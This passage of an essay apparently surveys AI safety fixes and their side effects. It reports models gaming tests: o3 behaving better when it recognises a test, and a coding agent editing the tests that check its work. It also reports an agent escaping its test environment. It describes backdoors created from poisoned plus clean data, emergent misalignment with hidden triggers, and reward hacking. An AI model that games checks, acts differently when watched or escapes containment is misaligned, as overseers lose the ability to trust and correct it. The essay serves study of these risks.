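| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Say that the code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing gave the most misleading results. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent with the cue. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have thought the model was fine.

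Later training on harmless chats worked much better. It left about one misaligned answer in 240 with the cue, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The teaching cue had much less effect on GPT-4o (0.3 per cent) than on GPT-4.1.

The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when they told it that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they changed this to a fishing trip.

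Most of these failures are old ones that the fixes hid. Dubiński and colleagues report that the fixes also reduced misbehaviour when the cue was present, so the models generally behaved better than they would have without a fix. The main danger is that developers will trust a clean test result too much. Penalising a model for its stated reasoning can cause a similar problem by making that reasoning less informative.

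### Inoculation prompting

A version of the third fix, called inoculation prompting, adds the same instruction to every bad training example. The instruction is to produce the bad behaviour, or is worded to make it seem reasonable, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction and does not show it when the instruction is absent.

Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a data set that made GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Hitler. The data set contained 90 questions with answers that matched his biography, all in a distinctive format, and 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in that format, the model trained without inoculation answered Hitler 31 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the instruction, though they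 still gave the name Hitler nearly every time when it was present.

That instruction invites a strange character, so the result is not very surprising. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought the persona back at substantial rates, which is more worrying. The fix had given an old failure new triggers. In every training run, a different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona, which returned only when the test used very similar wording. Developers would have found it hard to predict which prompt would work better.

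Inoculation prompting can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid's team also found that ordinary feedback training left a model with misbehaviour that appeared only in some contexts.

Anthropic's setting differs from most of these experiments because the model learns from answers it wrote itself, including its reasoning. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, about 12 per cent of its later answers were misaligned if it had written the false answers itself, compared with about 22 per cent if another model had. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. However, Qwen3-32B did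 not benefit substantially from learning from its own answers. Including the reasoning also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Clean data that created a backdoor

In the mixing experiments, the bad data was harmful by itself and adding harmless data limited the damage. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that when bad data has little effect alone, adding harmless data can create a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Developers might overlook this risk if they assume from the mixing experiments that adding harmless data can at worst do nothing.

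In their simplest example, the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only the numbers, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model, written for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this mixture answered 72 per cent of questions from Michael in German, and none from anyone else.

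Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model cannot tell from the first set of lists whether the German influence goes with the number task or with the name Michael, because the two always appear together. Training tends to link it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions don't involve the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves only the name to explain it. Their formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is:

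strength = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, and c is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples:

- With no clean data, the strength is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03.
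- With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76.
- With 100,000 unrelated clean examples, it stays at about 0.03.

The second result is close to the measured 72 per cent, but this is weak support because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula also can't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

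A German habit is harmless, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with misalignment. They used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded, and added an inoculation prompt to each. Every training set had 970 examples. The researchers measured misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt present:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.3% |
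| Reward hacking only | 6.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% the model's own clean answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% general instructions | 9.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% school maths problems | 6.0% |

The set mixed with the model's own clean answers contained a fifth as many reward-hacking examples as the unmixed set, but training on it led to more than twice as many misaligned answers. With an ordinary prompt, 4.5 per cent of the mixed model's answers were misaligned, about the same as for the original model. This looks like a new failure, because the model trained only on reward hacking mostly passed the test that the mixed model failed.

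However, Clarke and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per mixture, and reported each run at its worst point. They have not shown that the effect occurs in the much larger models that companies release. In earlier studies that they review, clean data weakened the effects of poisoned data, made them more specific to a trigger, or made little difference.

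A developer could avoid the problem by removing whatever distinguishes the bad examples from the clean ones. When the researchers deleted the names from the number prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. They suggest standardising the templates and source labels in training data, but have not yet tested this as a defence. Standardising would also conflict with inoculation prompting, which works by giving the bad examples a distinctive instruction.

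### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability by removing the data that teaches it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks for British and American government testers. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

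*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced its model's unintended hacking ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software and compared it with a version trained with both left in.

The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score as 33.3 per cent. The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

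Whether the removal succeeded depends on the goal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Open weights are model files that anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, and the removal took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. The fix met the company's goal, but a model that solves four-fifths of the tasks is still dangerous if attackers use it.

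The removal also harms defenders, who need similar skills to find flaws in their own software. Moonshot itself argues that open models help them do this. The published comparison measures only attacks, so it is unclear how much defensive ability the model lost. The model did well on ordinary coding, scoring 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

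No new failure from the removal is known, so it is better described as a weak fix than a regrettable one. It was probably still better than releasing the unfiltered version. But an open release is much harder to correct than the GPT-4o update was. Moonshot can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with enough computing power could train the missing material back in. Offering the model only through its own service would have let Moonshot monitor use and block attacks, but defenders could not have run and adapted the model themselves.

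## Testing AI safety fixes before requiring them

Moonshot decided on its own to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so other companies can do something different if that turns out badly. A rule that every company has to follow is harder to correct. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such a rule, which would set shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, measured mainly by perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) replied that such a limit has serious drawbacks, including that it could push companies towards a riskier way of training.

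In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues had warned more generally that popular proposals such as licensing and auditing can miss the problem they target or conflict with other goals. For example, a licence that only large companies can afford might keep some dangerous models off the market but also concentrate power in a few firms. The comparisons with chemicals below do not come from Guha and colleagues, OpenAI or Anthropic.

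### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens:

- The average of −ln(probability) is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39. This is the model's loss.
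- Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, which here is 4.

On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. Each number can be calculated from the other, so people in this debate use the terms almost interchangeably. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports perplexity scores that fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. These must be losses, because perplexity cannot be below 1.

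The proposal concerns a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later reinforcement learning can make the model much better at solving problems without changing this loss.

### The case for a limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. He wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to pass a limit until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them.

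A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on the capability gap between people and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In the post, OpenAI did not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had already called in September for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

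Loss has some advantages as a measure. Models eventually get nearly everything right on a test of a particular skill, which makes the test uninformative. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many such tests have become obsolete. Developers can also forecast loss fairly accurately before a training run, so they could apply a limit before the model exists.

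There is also some evidence for thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, and on some tasks they did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level. But these models were all trained on the same kind of data and split text into tokens the same way, unlike models from rival companies.

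Loss is probably a better measure than computing power, which some laws use. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. A more efficient training method can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, and a limit on loss would at least reflect the improvement if it happened in pretraining.

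### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's, but he argues that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
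| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss is not necessarily weak.

The second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises Kaplan's point that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For instance, a company could leave text resembling the test material out of pretraining and add it later. The limit would give companies a reason to understate their models' abilities, whereas they usually try to inflate their test scores.

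Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, and Anthropic used different data and units. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Holding companies to the same standard would require a shared test, or separate limits that the companies agreed were equivalent.

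A limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments (simulated tasks with automatic grading) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the time under a limit to improve their training methods, and capability might then jump as soon as they were allowed to continue.

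These objections are weaker if a limit on loss is combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposed. But he has not settled which ones, and a limit on loss alone would be the simplest to adopt. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

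His measures have weaknesses too. A company learns a model's final capability only after training it, which may be too late to prevent an accident during training or testing. It could also stop training just below the limit and add the remaining capability later. A combination of measures would be harder to game than any single one, though a company might still exploit the weakest one.

### Comparison with the limit on refrigerants

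Europe's rule for refrigerants in new cars also limited only one property, global warming potential, which could be no more than 150. Carmakers met the limit with the gas that needed the least redesign, and the rule gave them no reason to avoid the persistent acid that gas forms. A limit on loss would similarly leave AI companies free to use more reinforcement learning, which they already know how to do.

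The refrigerant limit was stronger than a limit on AI models' loss would be in two respects. Global warming potential is a physical property of a gas, so carmakers could not alter it by changing how they filled the air conditioner. The rule also achieved its immediate purpose, because the new gas causes less than 1 per cent as much warming per kilogram as the old one. AI companies, however, could comply with a limit on loss while their models' capabilities kept rising.

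Something like this has already happened without a limit. OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more reinforcement learning.

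Pretraining has since become important again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. Some of this may be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. But if the trend is real, a limit on loss would now constrain an important source of progress. It would probably slow AI development overall, because companies already use reinforcement learning heavily and could not fully replace the lost gains.

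A limit on loss would be a regrettable substitution only if a capability gained through reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the same capability gained through pretraining. Kaplan's evidence about flawed environments shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not that it is more dangerous than pretraining for an equal gain in capability, so the concern is plausible but still unproven. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make misaligned traits more common, and such measurements could help settle the question.

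### How AI differs from chemicals

A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Once a company releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. In this respect, open weights resemble a persistent chemical, but developers can avoid the problem by not releasing the weights, while nobody could control how long MTBE would last in groundwater.

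Testing AI is also much faster. A standard cancer study takes two years, but developers can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. They can also train two copies of a model, one with a fix and one without, and see what the fix changes.

A toxicity study of n-hexane in one laboratory applies to mechanics everywhere because the molecule is always the same, but the same AI safety fix can work differently in different models. For example, telling models during training that insecure code was for teaching worked much better for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests for each new model.

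Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model was also more likely to mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Volkswagen's diesel software similarly detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

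Finally, a failure can spread through the text a model writes. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on traits, as happened with the habit of answering in German. A company that withdraws a faulty model may therefore still have the problem in its training data. If the company has recorded which data came from that model, deleting it is easier than cleaning an aquifer, but the company cannot delete text that users have already published online.

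### What an assessment would contain

The methods for comparing chemicals suggest a similar assessment for safety fixes. It should start with the failure, described precisely enough that developers can tell whether it has gone. Suppose a coding agent sometimes edits the tests that check its work, so that faulty code passes. The company could then compare several options:

| Option | What might go wrong |
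|---|---|
| Penalise the agent whenever the grader catches it cheating | It learns to cheat in ways the grader misses |
| Tell the agent during training that cheating is acceptable there, so that it does not cheat elsewhere | Cheating returns when a user's request resembles the training instruction |
| Repair the training tasks that reward cheating | The work is slow and may miss some tasks |
| Block the agent from editing tests | It cannot do legitimate work on tests, and may cheat in another way |
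| Keep the previous model, or release nothing | Users lose the improvements, and the previous model may cheat too |

A company that looked only for a better penalty would be like a paint maker that looked only for another biocide. Blocking the agent's access to the tests might be enough for now, and it would leave the agent's training unchanged while the company repaired the tasks.

The company should then test the leading options on measures it did not use to develop them. If the developers adjusted a fix until the agent passed a set of tasks, good results on those tasks are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. People who did not design the fix should write the new tests and include cues that resemble the training data.

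The number of tests also matters. If the agent cheats on one task in 1,000, a trial of 100 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a single case. It takes about 3,000 tasks to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and someone still has to recognise the cheating. This is one reason to release a fix in stages. If users give the agent a million tasks a day, releasing the fix for 1 per cent of those tasks would cover 10,000 on the first day, including about ten cases of cheating.

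A staged release helps only if the company monitors for the right problem, which OpenAI did not do in its trial of the GPT-4o update. The company should also decide beforehand what result would make it reverse the change, and keep the previous version ready. A company cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them, so it has good reason to offer the model through its own service first.

Companies could assess the perplexity limit in much the same way. The failure they need to prevent is a model that people can no longer monitor. They could limit loss, limit final capability, combine the two limits, or pause training. Another option, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is to wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

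Some of the tests would need few resources. OpenAI and Anthropic could check which of their past models each proposed limit would have stopped. They could also ask a team to raise a small model's loss without making it less capable. A larger experiment could compare two equally capable models, one with more pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning, to see which behaves worse.

### What companies already have to do

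The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers much of such an assessment. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most advanced models for risks that include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For these models, they must check that their safety measures hold up when people try to defeat them, and report to the EU's AI Office. They must also monitor the models after release, and restrict or withdraw any that pose an unacceptable risk.

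The code also requires companies to describe the limitations of their safety measures. It gives the example that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to identify later. The fixes for emergent misalignment had a similar problem, since they made models look safer in ordinary tests than they were. But the code has no general rule requiring companies to compare a fix with other fixes, which would be a stronger requirement than describing its limitations.

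Companies' own frameworks concentrate on severe harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. Before releasing a model with a high capability in one of these areas, OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable.

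Putting the most effort into the worst harms makes sense, but a fix may cause a harm that isn't listed among them. Neither framework's main categories would have covered the GPT-4o update. OpenAI promised afterwards to consider blocking a release over problems with a model's personality or reliability, and to let some users test models earlier.

### The cost of waiting

While a company tests a fix, its model keeps failing in the old way. The earlier example of a new substitute B, which had a 10 per cent chance of being three times as harmful as the original, shows how much the length of the test matters. With a one-year test and no tolerable stopgap, testing first cost 211 units of harm over ten years. Adopting B at once and withdrawing it after two years if it proved harmful cost 158. With a one-week test, the figures change:

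- Testing first costs about 2 for the week's delay, 5 for the test and 118 afterwards, or about 125 in total.
- Adopting B at once costs 118, plus 20 for each year that a harmful B stays in use.

Testing first is therefore better unless people would notice a harmful B and withdraw it within about four months. With the one-year test, it was better only if they would take more than four years and eight months. The units are invented, but by the same reasoning, a week of testing is probably worthwhile for most safety fixes whose failures might be hard to notice, such as a backdoor that responds only to one topic. When a failure would be obvious and the company could withdraw the model within a day, applying the fix at once and testing it afterwards may be better.

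While a fix is being tested, companies can often limit the harm by going back to the previous model, requiring a person to approve risky actions, or switching off a feature.

Delaying the perplexity limit to test it could be harmful. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will fall by 0.078 during a six-month assessment, as much as it would have in three and a half years at the earlier rate. Companies can slow down on their own in the meantime. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki hopes such slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. But OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position,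 so companies may be unwilling to slow down for long.

A provisional limit on both loss and final capability seems better than waiting for a perfect measure, and safer than limiting loss alone. Governments labelled HCFCs "transitional substances" in 1990 but did not agree on an end date until 1992, so companies adopting a provisional AI limit would benefit from setting its review date at the start.
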